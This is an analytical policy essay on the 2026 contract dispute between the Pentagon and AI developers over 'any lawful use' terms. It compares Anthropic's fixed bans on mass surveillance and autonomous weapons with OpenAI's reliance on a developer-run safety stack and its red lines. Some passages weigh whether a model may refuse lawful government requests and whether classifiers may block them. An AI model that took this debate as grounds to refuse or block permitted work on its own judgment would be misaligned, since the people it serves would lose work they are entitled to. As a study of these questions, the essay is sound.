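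A customer that accepts only legal limits also has reason to object when the software refuses a lawful request. A contract document that The Intercept obtained calls for "OpenAI Mission Models" designed for national security with "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI says this was a Pentagon draft and that it rejected the phrase. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract but withdrew the confirmation hours later, and the Pentagon now says the phrase is in no active contract with OpenAI. The February 27 update that OpenAI did sign has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted its text. The document is good evidence that the Pentagon asked for minimal refusal rates, but it doesn't establish what OpenAI agreed to.

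### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration tried to apply the standard well beyond defense. Its March draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have covered AI bought through its government-wide contracts. Contractors would have granted an irrevocable license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a supplier's "discretionary policies," although suppliers would not have had to retrain their models to comply.

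The drafters also wrote the clause to override a vendor's usage policy. They treated it as part of the schedule of supplies and services, which comes first in the order of precedence, and added that it would control in any conflict with the supplier's own terms. Any prohibitions a developer kept on its website would have had no effect on these contracts.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation conceded in its *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026) that an "any lawful use" standard "may sound reasonable," but it objected to the license. Industry also objected to the license and to much else in the draft. GSA published a revision on June 17 without the "any lawful use" license or the ban on refusals. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) that the revision limited the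 government's license to the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order, and to the product's commercially available features.

The agency issued a final text in late September as a class deviation, a change to its buying rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the text took effect on October 19, and its list of changes made after June does not include a return of the broad license. The clause still overrides conflicting terms of service, as the law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, but it mainly protects government data. A ban on a particular use could still apply unless it conflicts with the clause's requirements.

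Oversight in the final clause is still one-sided, with the government supervising the supplier. According to Will, the government may test a model for bias, safety and "other factors determined by the Government," and may suspend its use at any time. The government also expects the supplier to report, within seven days, material changes that weaken the model's safeguards.

The General Services Administration proposed the standard publicly and dropped it after objections. That same spring, the Pentagon reportedly got Google to accept it in a private negotiation. The Pentagon could bargain with each company separately, and each company knew that its rivals might sign.

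The Pentagon's guidance on buying AI, dated October 20, 2026, addresses Hegseth's other complaint. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes templates for documenting and enforcing the White House's "Unbiased AI Principles," which require truthful and politically neutral models. Compliance is mandatory, but the military services and agencies may adapt the contract language to each purchase. Harper mentions no "any lawful use" wording, so the guidance does not show that the department met Hegseth's July deadline for such language.

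### The comparison with aircraft makers

Michael says he told Anthropic, "You don't tell me where I can fly a plane to." He added that the military decides where to fly the planes it buys from Boeing or Lockheed, and that it should also decide how to use a model.

Like an aircraft maker, a company whose model helps plan a strike does not have the intelligence behind it or a legal duty to weigh the risk to civilians, whereas the commander has both. Either kind of company can express its moral objections before the sale by declining to bid. Tom's Hardware reports that Google dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. The government can likewise choose another supplier. Even the judge who struck down Anthropic's supply-chain risk designation in August 2026 wrote that the military should have wide latitude in choosing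 its suppliers.

But declining to bid works best when the product has a known purpose. A company that builds a bomber knows roughly what it has agreed to, but a general-purpose model supplied to summarize maintenance records can also compile files on citizens. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the supplier must accept both uses or neither. The Pentagon reported in May that 1.3 million of its personnel had used its AI platform, GenAI.mil, in five months, so no supplier could foresee more than a fraction of the uses. The technology's generality, which Michael cites as a reason not to list permitted uses in advance, is an equally good reason for a supplier to name the few uses it never meant to support.

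Aircraft also come with operating limits, such as a maximum speed or load. A manufacturer that publishes such a limit is describing what the aircraft can safely do, not choosing targets. Anthropic defended its restrictions partly on the same ground, arguing that its models were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The comparison supports a duty to warn but doesn't justify a prohibition, because an air force can exceed a published limit at its own risk. It gives even less support to the ban on mass surveillance, since a perfectly reliable model could make such surveillance worse.

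A delivered aircraft mostly stays the same until its owner agrees to modify it, whereas the developer of a hosted model can replace the model or change its filters. Even on a classified network, where the supplier has much less access, Hegseth's 30-day rule means the supplier will keep delivering new versions. Under the July 2025 contracts, the companies' engineers also refine their products with the military. The developer therefore keeps making decisions about how the system behaves long after the sale.

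This continuing role supports both sides. It makes the developer more responsible for what its model does than a manufacturer is for an aircraft it shipped ten years ago, but it also gives the developer more power over operations, which Michael objects to. This differs from weapons manufacturing in degree, because modern aircraft also depend on their makers for software and repairs. Toh and Mullins trace the Pentagon's dependence on AI companies to decades of privatization in weapons and military technology.

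### A customer that interprets its own rules

Critics of the lawful-use standard mainly object that the customer decides what it means. The Pentagon's lawyers judge whether a use is lawful, often in secret, and many of the rules they apply are directives that the department wrote and can rewrite. An "any lawful use" clause also permits whatever existing law does not address, including some forms of surveillance and weapons autonomy.

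Hegseth's memorandum makes the objection stronger. It orders the department's AI guidance rewritten and creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any department requirement not in statute. Michael, who argues that the law is a sufficient limit, sets up and oversees the board as under secretary for research and engineering. The memorandum presents the board as a way to speed up matters such as testing, certification and contracting. It does not show that the board would waive the rules on weapons or surveillance, but it does not exclude them either.

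Defenders of the standard reply that the Pentagon is not the only judge of its own actions. Courts can rule on unlawful conduct, Congress can change the law or withhold money, and inspectors general can investigate. But a supplier that enforces its own usage policy interprets rules that it wrote and can revise, and it is not accountable to voters. This is a strong argument against giving companies the final decision, and Khlaaf's complaint about corporate power supports it.

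However, these checks work slowly and unevenly on classified activity. A plaintiff must show an injury to sue, and people seldom know that an intelligence agency has collected their messages. In 2013, the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups could not challenge foreign-intelligence surveillance because they could not show that the government would intercept their communications. By law, the defense secretary can halt an inspector general's inquiry into sensitive operations or intelligence, although Congress must then receive a report. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general.

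Congress has the strongest tools, because it can turn a directive into a statute that no board can waive. It has used them a little. Lee and colleagues point to a provision of the 2026 defense policy act that requires a Pentagon team to create ways to check that the AI models it develops and buys comply with ethical principles. They also expect the Pentagon to favor speed and fewer constraints on use when it carries out the act. When Google signed in April 2026, Axios reported that Congress was far from passing limits on military AI.

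The Pentagon has a strong case for making the final decision about a lawful strike, because a supplier has neither the information nor the authority to make it. Its case is weaker for uses that no statute clearly covers, because the only limit on them may be a rule that the department can waive. A supplier that prohibited one of those uses would not be overruling a decision by Congress.

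## The case for fixed prohibitions in the contract

Anthropic agreed to nearly everything the Pentagon wanted, but insisted that the contract prohibit mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons because it did not trust existing law to rule those uses out.

Anthropic does not object to military work as such. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the jobs Claude already does for the Pentagon and other agencies. According to Anthropic's complaint, the cyber work can be offensive. The general rule of Amodei, the company's chief executive, is to support national defense in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries," as quoted in Scientific American. That rule explains the ban on mass surveillance but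 not really the ban on autonomous weapons, since a democracy may well want such weapons. Amodei mostly defends the weapons ban on other grounds.

### The reason for each exclusion

Amodei supports lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, but he objects that too much domestic surveillance is lawful. An agency can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. One such record reveals little. Analysts could always combine many of them to study one person, but no agency had enough analysts to do this for everyone, and AI removes that limit. Anthropic adds in its complaint that such techniques were unimaginable when Congress wrote the surveillance laws. If so, those laws don't address mass surveillance of this kind, and a supplier can't count on them to prevent it.

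The objection to autonomous weapons is mainly about reliability. Anthropic says it has never trained or tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, and a model that can answer the same prompt in two ways might kill civilians or American troops by mistake. Amodei says partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, are vital to defending democracy, and he thinks fully autonomous ones may prove critical too. He says that he offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models reliable enough, but that the Pentagon did not accept.

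Anthropic could drop the weapons ban once a model passed an agreed set of tests, but the surveillance ban would still have a purpose until Congress restricted what agencies can do with purchased data. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) obscures this difference by describing Claude as unsafe for both uses.

Keeping people involved in killing also has a political purpose, which better software would not remove. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy's Safeguard* (2026) presents a human in the "kill chain," the sequence of decisions before a lethal strike, as a protection for democracy. Soldiers can refuse to fire on their fellow citizens, so a government that wanted to use force at home would need their consent less if software did the firing. Amodei comes close to this argument when he writes that autonomous weapons lack the judgment of trained troops,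 but he treats that lack as something proper guardrails could fix.

### How a fixed prohibition works

A contract that bans only what Pentagon directives forbid becomes looser whenever the department relaxes those directives. Suppose the contract instead specifically bars analysts from using the supplier's model to build profiles of Americans from purchased data. A new directive or even a new statute might make those profiles lawful, but it wouldn't by itself amend the contract, so analysts still couldn't use the model to build them until the supplier signed a change.

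The protection has limits. Congress can pass a law that overrides the contract, and the government can end the contract and buy a model from someone else. If the contract also has an "any lawful use" clause, the prohibition must take precedence over it, or the clause could permit the prohibited use.

The contract's wording also affects what the model may refuse. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the commentator thezvi reports, partly from private sources, that both sides believed an "all lawful use" clause would make it illegal for a developer to build safeguards that refuse lawful and otherwise safe requests. Under a fixed prohibition, the forbidden request would itself breach the contract, so the developer could build the model to refuse it. Thezvi does not vouch for this legal theory, but it helps explain why the two sides fought so hard over wording that a supplier would struggle to enforce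 in court.

A prohibition also needs definitions, and Anthropic's wording varies. thezvi points out that "domestic mass surveillance" is not a standard term in American law. The complaint refers to surveillance of "Americans," which would cover a citizen living in Paris but not a German student in Ohio. Amodei uses "domestic" in his statement, which a lawyer could read as covering the student but not the citizen. "Mass" might refer to the number of people whose records the software searches or to the number it reports on.

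Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, devised a good test case while looking for loopholes in OpenAI's contract. An analyst with commercially purchased records asks a model who in Tulsa went to the mosque and booked a trip to New York. If the model searches records on the whole city and returns four names, whether that is mass surveillance depends on whether "mass" refers to the number of people searched or the number named. The analyst might also be looking for a foreign terrorist group's contact, which could make the query the kind of lawful foreign intelligence work that Anthropic accepts. The query may not even be "surveillance," because, according to Carson, intelligence agencies do not use that word for analyzing commercial data.

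To settle the matter, a clause would have to describe the prohibited activity instead of just naming it. It might forbid analysts from searching bulk data about people in the United States unless they start from a named suspect. The Tulsa query would clearly break that rule, and the Pentagon would know what it was agreeing not to do.

"Fully autonomous" is just as ambiguous. Amodei's definition covers weapons that choose and attack targets with no person in the loop at all. The complaint refers to lethal autonomous warfare "without human oversight." Emil Michael gives the example of a laser that shoots down drones attacking a base. It may pick and hit its targets without help, but a soldier switched it on and can switch it off. Both definitions probably allow the laser, since a person is still involved and destroying an unmanned drone isn't lethal. If the same laser fired at crewed aircraft,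 the answer would depend on whether a soldier who only watches counts as being in the loop. A usable definition would state whether a person must approve each target or only the area and the time, and whether the rule changes when the targets are people.

### The negotiation up to February 27, 2026

Anthropic's restrictions predated its dispute with the Pentagon. PPC Land reports that the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 and went roughly a year without suggesting that Anthropic's terms endangered national security. When Anthropic announced its 2025 agreement with the Pentagon, it cited its "strict usage policies" as one reason Claude suited sensitive work.

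Michael took over the military's AI portfolio in August 2025, reviewed the contracts and decided that Anthropic's terms were too restrictive, according to The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance*. In September, during talks about putting Claude on the GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon asked for the first time for permission to put it to "all lawful uses." Anthropic says it substantially agreed, except for the two exclusions. Later in 2025, the Pentagon extended the demand to all current and future deployments of Claude and sent partial contract language.

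Michael describes about three months of talks in which officials put scenarios to Anthropic, and Anthropic sometimes offered narrow exceptions. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) dates the argument over hypersonic missiles to early December. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), the two sides gave "starkly different accounts" of a discussion about a hypothetical attack. Michael says Anthropic answered that he should call, which the company denies. Anthropic's complaint cites a February 25 NBC News report in which the company said the military could use its systems for missile defense. Both sides may be partly right, since an exception that Anthropic was willing to grant would still have worried Michael if he had to ask for it.

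Two events in January made a compromise harder. Hegseth's memorandum made the demand department policy, and the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, led to a second disputed conversation. A senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid, in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied this, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, and said its talks with the Pentagon concerned only its two limits, neither of which related to current operations.

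On February 15, Amodei wrote to Michael that the "back and forth on legal language" might have obscured some of Anthropic's intent. *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces the opening of the message, one of several that a court released in June. In *Anthropic*, Constantin (2026) reads the emails as evidence that Amodei's position stayed consistent and that the fight was about limits on use, not access to Claude.

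Hegseth met Amodei in Washington on February 24. By Anthropic's account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said he would love to work with the company. He then gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or force it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as a necessity.

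Two days later Amodei publicly refused, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the request. O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the company was not leaving the talks but objected to new contract language it had received. Amodei also offered to help with a smooth transition to another supplier and to keep Claude available until the transition was complete.

By then the two sides had agreed on most of the text. One dispute was over the phrase "as appropriate." Michael wanted the Pentagon to promise human oversight and to "retain the ability to override or disable the AI system" as appropriate. Anthropic's lawyers thought that phrase would let the department decide that no override was appropriate. Their concern was reasonable, although a commander might have a good reason to do without an override that an enemy could hijack.

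The other dispute was over bulk data. thezvi reports that Anthropic offered late in the negotiations to let the Pentagon use Claude on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act material, provided Claude did not have to analyze large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans. The Pentagon offered to drop most uses of "as appropriate" but insisted on that analysis. Coinlive summarizes an internal memo in which Amodei gave a similar account, writing that the Pentagon proposed at the end to delete a clause on the "bulk acquisition and analysis of data." Amodei later apologized for the tone of a leaked internal post from the same days and said it did not reflect his considered views, so the memo is weak evidence by itself.

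But Michael's own remarks suggest the same thing. He told Pirate Wires that Anthropic's two issues were "red herrings," and he complained that AI companies buy databases and scrape the internet while telling him he can't do the same. If these accounts are right, the Pentagon was more willing in private than in public to accept limits beyond the law, and the talks failed more over purchased data than over autonomous weapons.

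Before the deadline of 5:01 p.m. on Friday, February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk.

### Objections and Anthropic's replies

Fortune (2026) reported that Michael accused Anthropic of imposing "corporate laws" and Amodei of wanting to control the military. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) replies that the exclusions concern "high-level usage areas" and that operational decisions belong to the military. A company that declines a whole category of work isn't directing military operations, and Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. The reply is less convincing about the exceptions Anthropic offered during the talks. If officers have to describe a mission to a company and ask whether it qualifies,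 the company comes close to making an operational decision. A prohibition answers Michael best when it is clear enough for officers to apply without consulting the company.

He accuses Anthropic of hypocrisy in his remark about databases, and he is only partly right. Anthropic does collect public data on a vast scale, but its public policy also forbids commercial customers from tracking people without their consent, so it was not denying the government something it sold to everyone else. Unlike an AI company, a government that learns who attends a mosque can also detain those people.

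The official who spoke to Axios said that both exclusions have considerable gray area around them, and that the Pentagon cannot negotiate individual uses or risk having Claude unexpectedly block one. Amodei replied that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the exclusions had not slowed the military's adoption of its models. thezvi found nobody who claimed that Claude had refused a request it should have accepted.

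That record is some evidence, but it would not include analysts who decided not to ask. The Tulsa query suggests that the official was right about the gray area. A broader permission would not remove it, because "lawful" has a gray area too. But government lawyers would settle the doubtful cases instead of the supplier, so the Pentagon could get an answer internally. Anthropic could have reduced this advantage with precise definitions and a promise to answer questions within a fixed time.

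A supplier that writes its own policy can also change what it means. Critics can point to Anthropic's complaint, which asserts that its usage policy has "always prohibited" lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight, even though the public policy of June 2024 had dropped the word "utilize" from its weapons ban. The brief replies that the policy is "just a contractual limitation" and that Anthropic has never used it to exert control over customers. A better answer is that a fixed prohibition in a signed contract restrains the company too, because Anthropic can't add a third exclusion without the Pentagon's signature.

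The software's behavior is harder to hold constant than the contract's wording. Anthropic also builds its restrictions into Claude, so a new version could refuse more requests than the old one even if the contract stayed the same. The brief says the government tests and approves every model before deploying it, which should catch a large change in refusals, though perhaps not a subtle one.

Other critics think Anthropic prohibited too little. Four organizations filed a brief in its California case in support of neither side, and Abolitionist Law Center's *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026) summarizes their argument that the line against fully autonomous warfare does not address the danger semi-autonomous AI already poses to civilians. An officer who approves a long list of targets picked by a model, with a few seconds for each, still counts as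 a human in the loop. Anthropic's weapons clause would allow this, because it requires a person to take part in the decision but does not require that the person have time to think. Amodei presumably intends to allow it, since he calls partially autonomous weapons vital.

### What the refusal achieved

Anthropic's refusal did not keep the Pentagon from getting AI on the terms the Pentagon wanted. Google, OpenAI and xAI soon signed agreements for classified networks, and by June the Pentagon was testing their models as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Anthropic also lost its 2025 agreement with the Pentagon and received a designation over which the courts have divided. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that a district judge ruled for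 the company in August 2026, and C4ISRNet's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court ruled for the government in September.

Anthropic's stance influenced what its rivals asked for, or at least what they felt they had to mention. Google's reported contract addresses both of Anthropic's concerns, but only as statements of intent. OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. Within days of signing, OpenAI also announced an amendment on commercially acquired data, the issue over which Anthropic's talks had broken down. The timing makes Anthropic's influence likely, although OpenAI was also facing criticism for having rushed. Google staff also asked for similar limits, and in June employees of Google and OpenAI supported Anthropic in court (Briseño, 2026, *OpenAI,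 Google Workers Back Anthropic In DOD Usage Feud*).

The public also learned from the dispute that the Pentagon wanted to use AI to analyze bulk data on Americans. Few people outside the Pentagon would know this if Anthropic had signed quietly.

The result is discouraging as a way to bind the Pentagon, though, because few suppliers will ever bargain from a stronger position. Claude was the only frontier model on the department's classified networks, and the official who complained to Axios conceded that other companies were "just behind" in specialized government work. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes how alarmed defense leaders were by how much they depended on Anthropic. Michael also wanted the same terms for every lab, so any concession to Anthropic might have spread to the rest. Now that the Pentagon has other suppliers, a single developer that holds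 out has far less bargaining power. Several developers could insist on the same prohibitions together, but OpenAI believed that antitrust law prevented it from even discussing terms with Anthropic.

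## The case for lawful use with safeguards run by the developer

OpenAI agreed to permit all lawful uses, which Anthropic had refused to do, but it says it can still protect its red lines because it runs the software. It began negotiating with the Pentagon over classified networks on a Wednesday and signed an agreement on Friday, February 27, 2026, the day the government cut Anthropic off.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. To enforce them, OpenAI relies on the contract, a cloud-only service, a safety stack that it controls, and employees with security clearances who work with the customer. It argues that this works better than the approach of other labs, which it says have weakened their safeguards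 and rely mainly on usage policies.

### How control of the deployment could protect a red line

Suppose an analyst asks an OpenAI model Brad Carson's question about who in Tulsa went to the mosque and booked a trip to New York. With only a contract, OpenAI would have to find out about the query, show that it broke the terms, and pursue a remedy that might arrive a year later. A safety stack can act before the analyst sees an answer. A classifier may flag the question, the model may refuse it, or another classifier may block the reply. It is then up to the Pentagon to persuade OpenAI to lift the block.

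Tillipman (*Military AI Policy by Contract*, 2026) criticizes the deal but thinks the safety stack may be its most meaningful protection, because software can prevent a use that a contract can only address afterwards. OpenAI can also update its classifiers without the Pentagon's signature, with help from cleared safety researchers and engineers who see the system in use. If the weights stay on servers that OpenAI controls, the military can't retrain the model to pick targets, as Trope worried it might do with systems sold for reconnaissance.

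With this approach, OpenAI also concedes much of what Emil Michael wanted from Anthropic. Tillipman reports that Altman told employees at a company meeting, "You do not get to make operational decisions." OpenAI lets officials decide what the military does and claims control only over how its own product behaves.

Much of this was not new, however. According to thezvi, Anthropic's Claude Gov already had refusal training, classifiers that could block or flag requests, and on-site engineers who could monitor queries. Anthropic wanted contractual prohibitions as well as these safeguards, so OpenAI was wrong to present its own safeguards as the alternative to a usage policy alone. OpenAI did get an assurance that Anthropic lacked, that the Pentagon would use its models only in the cloud. But thezvi reports that Anthropic thought this made no difference, since any such use would run in the cloud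 anyway.

OpenAI says a cloud-only service cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because those would need a model running on the device. *All Lawful Use*, a 2026 guest post by anonymous writers on the blog Astral Codex Ten, replies that a model in the cloud can steer a drone remotely, just as a human pilot can. The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* adds that a connection to a server does not put a person in the chain of decisions. OpenAI's argument has some practical force for drones, because an enemy can jam the link, but much less for something like Michael's anti-drone laser, which sits on a base and could be connected by cable.

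The embedded engineers may also be less of a safeguard than OpenAI suggests. The February 27 amendment, which The Intercept obtained, provides for engineers who help government staff install and use the system. They can go to "warfighting support settings," including combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. This is technical support, and an engineer whose job is to make the system useful to a commander is in an awkward position to report on how the commander uses it. A national security lawyer consulted for *All Lawful Use* doubted that the Pentagon would keep OpenAI staff meaningfully involved in sensitive work.

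### Whether the safeguards may block a lawful request

OpenAI's theory depends on whether its safety stack may block requests that the law allows. If it may, OpenAI has roughly the veto that the Pentagon refused to give Anthropic. Otherwise, the stack helps enforce the law but adds no limit of its own.

OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over the stack. But the contract also permits all lawful purposes, and Tillipman points out in Washington Technology that no published provision settles which prevails. *All Lawful Use* cites a suggestion by Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works part-time at OpenAI, that the company may block some lawful uses. The paper calls it strange that OpenAI doesn't make more of this or publish the part of the agreement that guarantees it, since it is hard to see how the company's protections would work otherwise.

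The Pentagon's own statements suggest that it may not accept safeguards run by the developer. Hegseth's January memorandum ruled out "usage policy constraints," a phrase that Tillipman thinks can reasonably be read to cover technical guardrails as well as contract terms. The Pentagon had also asked for "all lawful uses" when OpenAI was deciding whether to offer ChatGPT on GenAI.mil. Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, reports that this meant OpenAI could not impose its own restrictions, whether moral or technical. OpenAI spent months considering whether its employees would accept the deployment before announcing the deal on February 9.

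Altman's remarks to employees suggest that OpenAI depends partly on the Pentagon's willingness to tolerate its safeguards. Altman hoped that having the best models would make the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them." He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." By May, seven other companies had agreements for classified networks, so the Pentagon can replace a supplier whose safeguards it dislikes more easily than it could in February. OpenAI therefore has a commercial reason to block less, even if its contract allows it to block more.

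### What the February clauses prohibit

The two paragraphs of the contract that OpenAI published begin by allowing the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes," which bans nothing by itself. The qualification that follows, "consistent with applicable law, operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols," adds little. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, note that "applicable law" repeats "lawful" and that operational requirements are whatever the department's operations require. They think the military could probably set the protocols too. OpenAI might argue that its safety stack is one of those protocols, but the published text does not mention the stack.

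Under the sentence on weapons, the system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons," but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." If no rule requires human control of a particular weapon, the sentence allows a model to direct it. Even where a rule does require human control, the word "independently" means the ban does not cover a model that proposes targets for an officer to approve.

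This is much weaker than the red line, which has no exception. Altman's announcement of the deal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, used a third wording, "human responsibility for the use of force, including for autonomous weapon systems." A commander can be responsible for a weapon that picks its own targets, so that wording also allows considerable autonomy.

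The contract narrows the third red line in the same way. It stops the system from taking over other high-stakes decisions only if they already "require approval by a human decisionmaker." OpenAI gives social credit as its example of what the red line forbids, but the clause would not apply if the Pentagon scored people for loyalty and no rule required a person to approve the scores.

The paragraph on weapons ends by requiring rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, citing Pentagon directive 3000.09. Howard and Versweyveld read this requirement as a description of existing policy that creates no duty under the contract. Their reading may be too harsh, because a court could treat "must undergo" as a promise, but even then the clause would require testing a weapon without banning its use.

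On surveillance, the February text requires intelligence work that involves private information to comply with the laws and directives listed in the contract. It also rules out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities." The last five words are hard to parse, but they appear to tie the ban to the law again. "Unconstrained" excludes very little, since a program that searched millions of people's records would be constrained if it required a supervisor's approval and deleted the results after five years. "Private information" may not cover records that a data broker sells to anyone who pays. The paragraph also forbids domestic law enforcement except where the Posse Comitatus Act, an 1878 law that restricts the use of troops as police, and other applicable law permit it.

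None of these sentences clearly bans a use that the law and Pentagon policy allow. Lawyers who read them at the time mostly agreed. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Howard and Versweyveld, found that the only real restriction beyond obeying the law was that the department must follow its own policy, which it can change whenever it wants. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, doubted that OpenAI had obtained substantive restrictions. Carson agreed with Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who had called everything after "all lawful use" mostly "window dressing."

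### The additions of March 2

Altman conceded that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy." After employee protests and a user boycott, OpenAI announced additional language on March 2. It bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals," consistent with applicable laws, including the Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. In another sentence, "the Department understands" this restriction to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of such people, including by buying or using commercially acquired personal data.

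The sentence on purchased data is the nearest thing to a fixed prohibition in the published contract. In comments reproduced by thezvi, Carson writes that this ban on using commercial datasets would go beyond current law if the Pentagon applied it in good faith. Tillipman is more doubtful, because the words "consistent with applicable laws" may make the ban depend on laws that the Pentagon interprets. But courts generally avoid interpretations that leave a term without effect, and the sentence would have almost no effect if it only banned what was already illegal. OpenAI could therefore make a respectable argument that the Pentagon gave something up.

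But the Pentagon's concession covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance. In *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, Laperruque (2026) explains that agencies generally describe their collection of Americans' data under the executive order on intelligence as incidental. He gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought location data generated by a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If one percent of them were Americans, the military acquired sensitive records on nearly a million Americans, arguably without deliberately tracking any of them.

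The terms "surveillance," "tracking" and "monitoring" leave gaps as well. Laperruque, like Carson, notes that the government does not count searches of data it already holds as "surveillance." Carson, playing an "evil" Pentagon general counsel, argues that "tracking" and "monitoring" imply persistence, so a single search with no named target would be neither. That reading would still allow the Tulsa query. In the same role, Carson welcomes the phrase "the Department understands" because "this limitation prohibits" would have been stronger. Carson thinks the Pentagon might read the text this way, but does not predict that it will.

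The term "U.S. persons" excludes some people who live in the country. In the surveillance act, it covers citizens and permanent residents but not people on student visas. The sentence on purchased data probably covers Americans abroad, because it does not repeat the word "domestic."

Ambiguous wording does less harm to OpenAI's approach than it would to Anthropic's, because OpenAI can build its own interpretation into the software. thezvi applies this argument to the March additions, which show what the parties intended and so give OpenAI grounds to train a classifier that blocks the Tulsa query, a search of purchased records on Americans, even if a clever lawyer could defend it. The Pentagon might dispute the block, but it would have to explain why the wording on purchased records did not cover that search.

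Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, offers a different defense of relying on law. According to The Decoder, she argues that people who don't trust the government to interpret laws and contracts have no reason to think Anthropic's prohibitions would have held either. She is right about a government that ignores its contracts. But a government that intends to honor them may still read vague terms in its own favor, and a precise prohibition gives it less room to do so.

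### Whether the contract freezes today's rules

OpenAI also claims that the Pentagon cannot loosen the contract by changing the rules it cites. The company writes that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons policies "as they exist today," so use of its systems "must still remain aligned with the current standards" even if those policies change. Asked about "applicable law," Mulligan replied that OpenAI intended it to mean "the law applicable at the time the contract is signed."

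The published text does not support such a broad claim. "Applicable law" ordinarily means the law in force when somebody acts. Howard and Versweyveld point out that parties can fix the law at the date of signing with a "freezing clause," which is found mainly in international investment agreements, and that OpenAI published no such clause. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Fortune (2026) that nothing OpenAI had released would stop the Pentagon from changing the policies.

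The best evidence that the agreement freezes existing rules is its reference to Directive 3000.09, dated January 25, 2023. Tillipman says in Washington Technology that the date gives OpenAI's reading limited support. However, the dated reference appears only in the sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, so even if the freeze works, it might preserve the 2023 testing rules while the Pentagon relaxes its rules on who must control the weapon. The surveillance paragraph also includes years, as in the "National Security Act of 1947," but those are parts of the laws' names and don't suggest that later amendments are excluded.

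Howard and Versweyveld go further and argue that the government could hardly agree to a freeze. They cite a 1911 Supreme Court case about a couple to whom a railroad had given free passes for life. Congress later banned free passes, and the Court held that the railroad could not be made to honor them. The case shows that a new law can override a promise to do what the law now forbids, but not that a looser law cancels a stricter promise, because the Pentagon could obey both by continuing to avoid the use it had promised to avoid.

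A closer precedent is *United States v. Winstar* (1996), in which regulators had promised savings institutions favorable accounting treatment that Congress then abolished. Howard and Versweyveld note that the contracts' requirement to comply with "all applicable statutes" did not fix the law as it stood at signing. But the Court also held the government liable for breaking its promise. A well-drafted clause that did fix the law at signing might therefore entitle OpenAI to damages if the Pentagon broke it, though probably not to a court order making the Pentagon stop.

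### The documents released in September 2026

OpenAI did not state the type of agreement in February, but 2026 contract documents that The Intercept obtained help to identify it. They update OpenAI's 2025 prototype deal, which the procurement database HigherGov lists as an other transaction agreement, now extended to June 2027. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. Under this type of agreement, its right to terminate depends on what the parties negotiated, and they have not published a termination clause.

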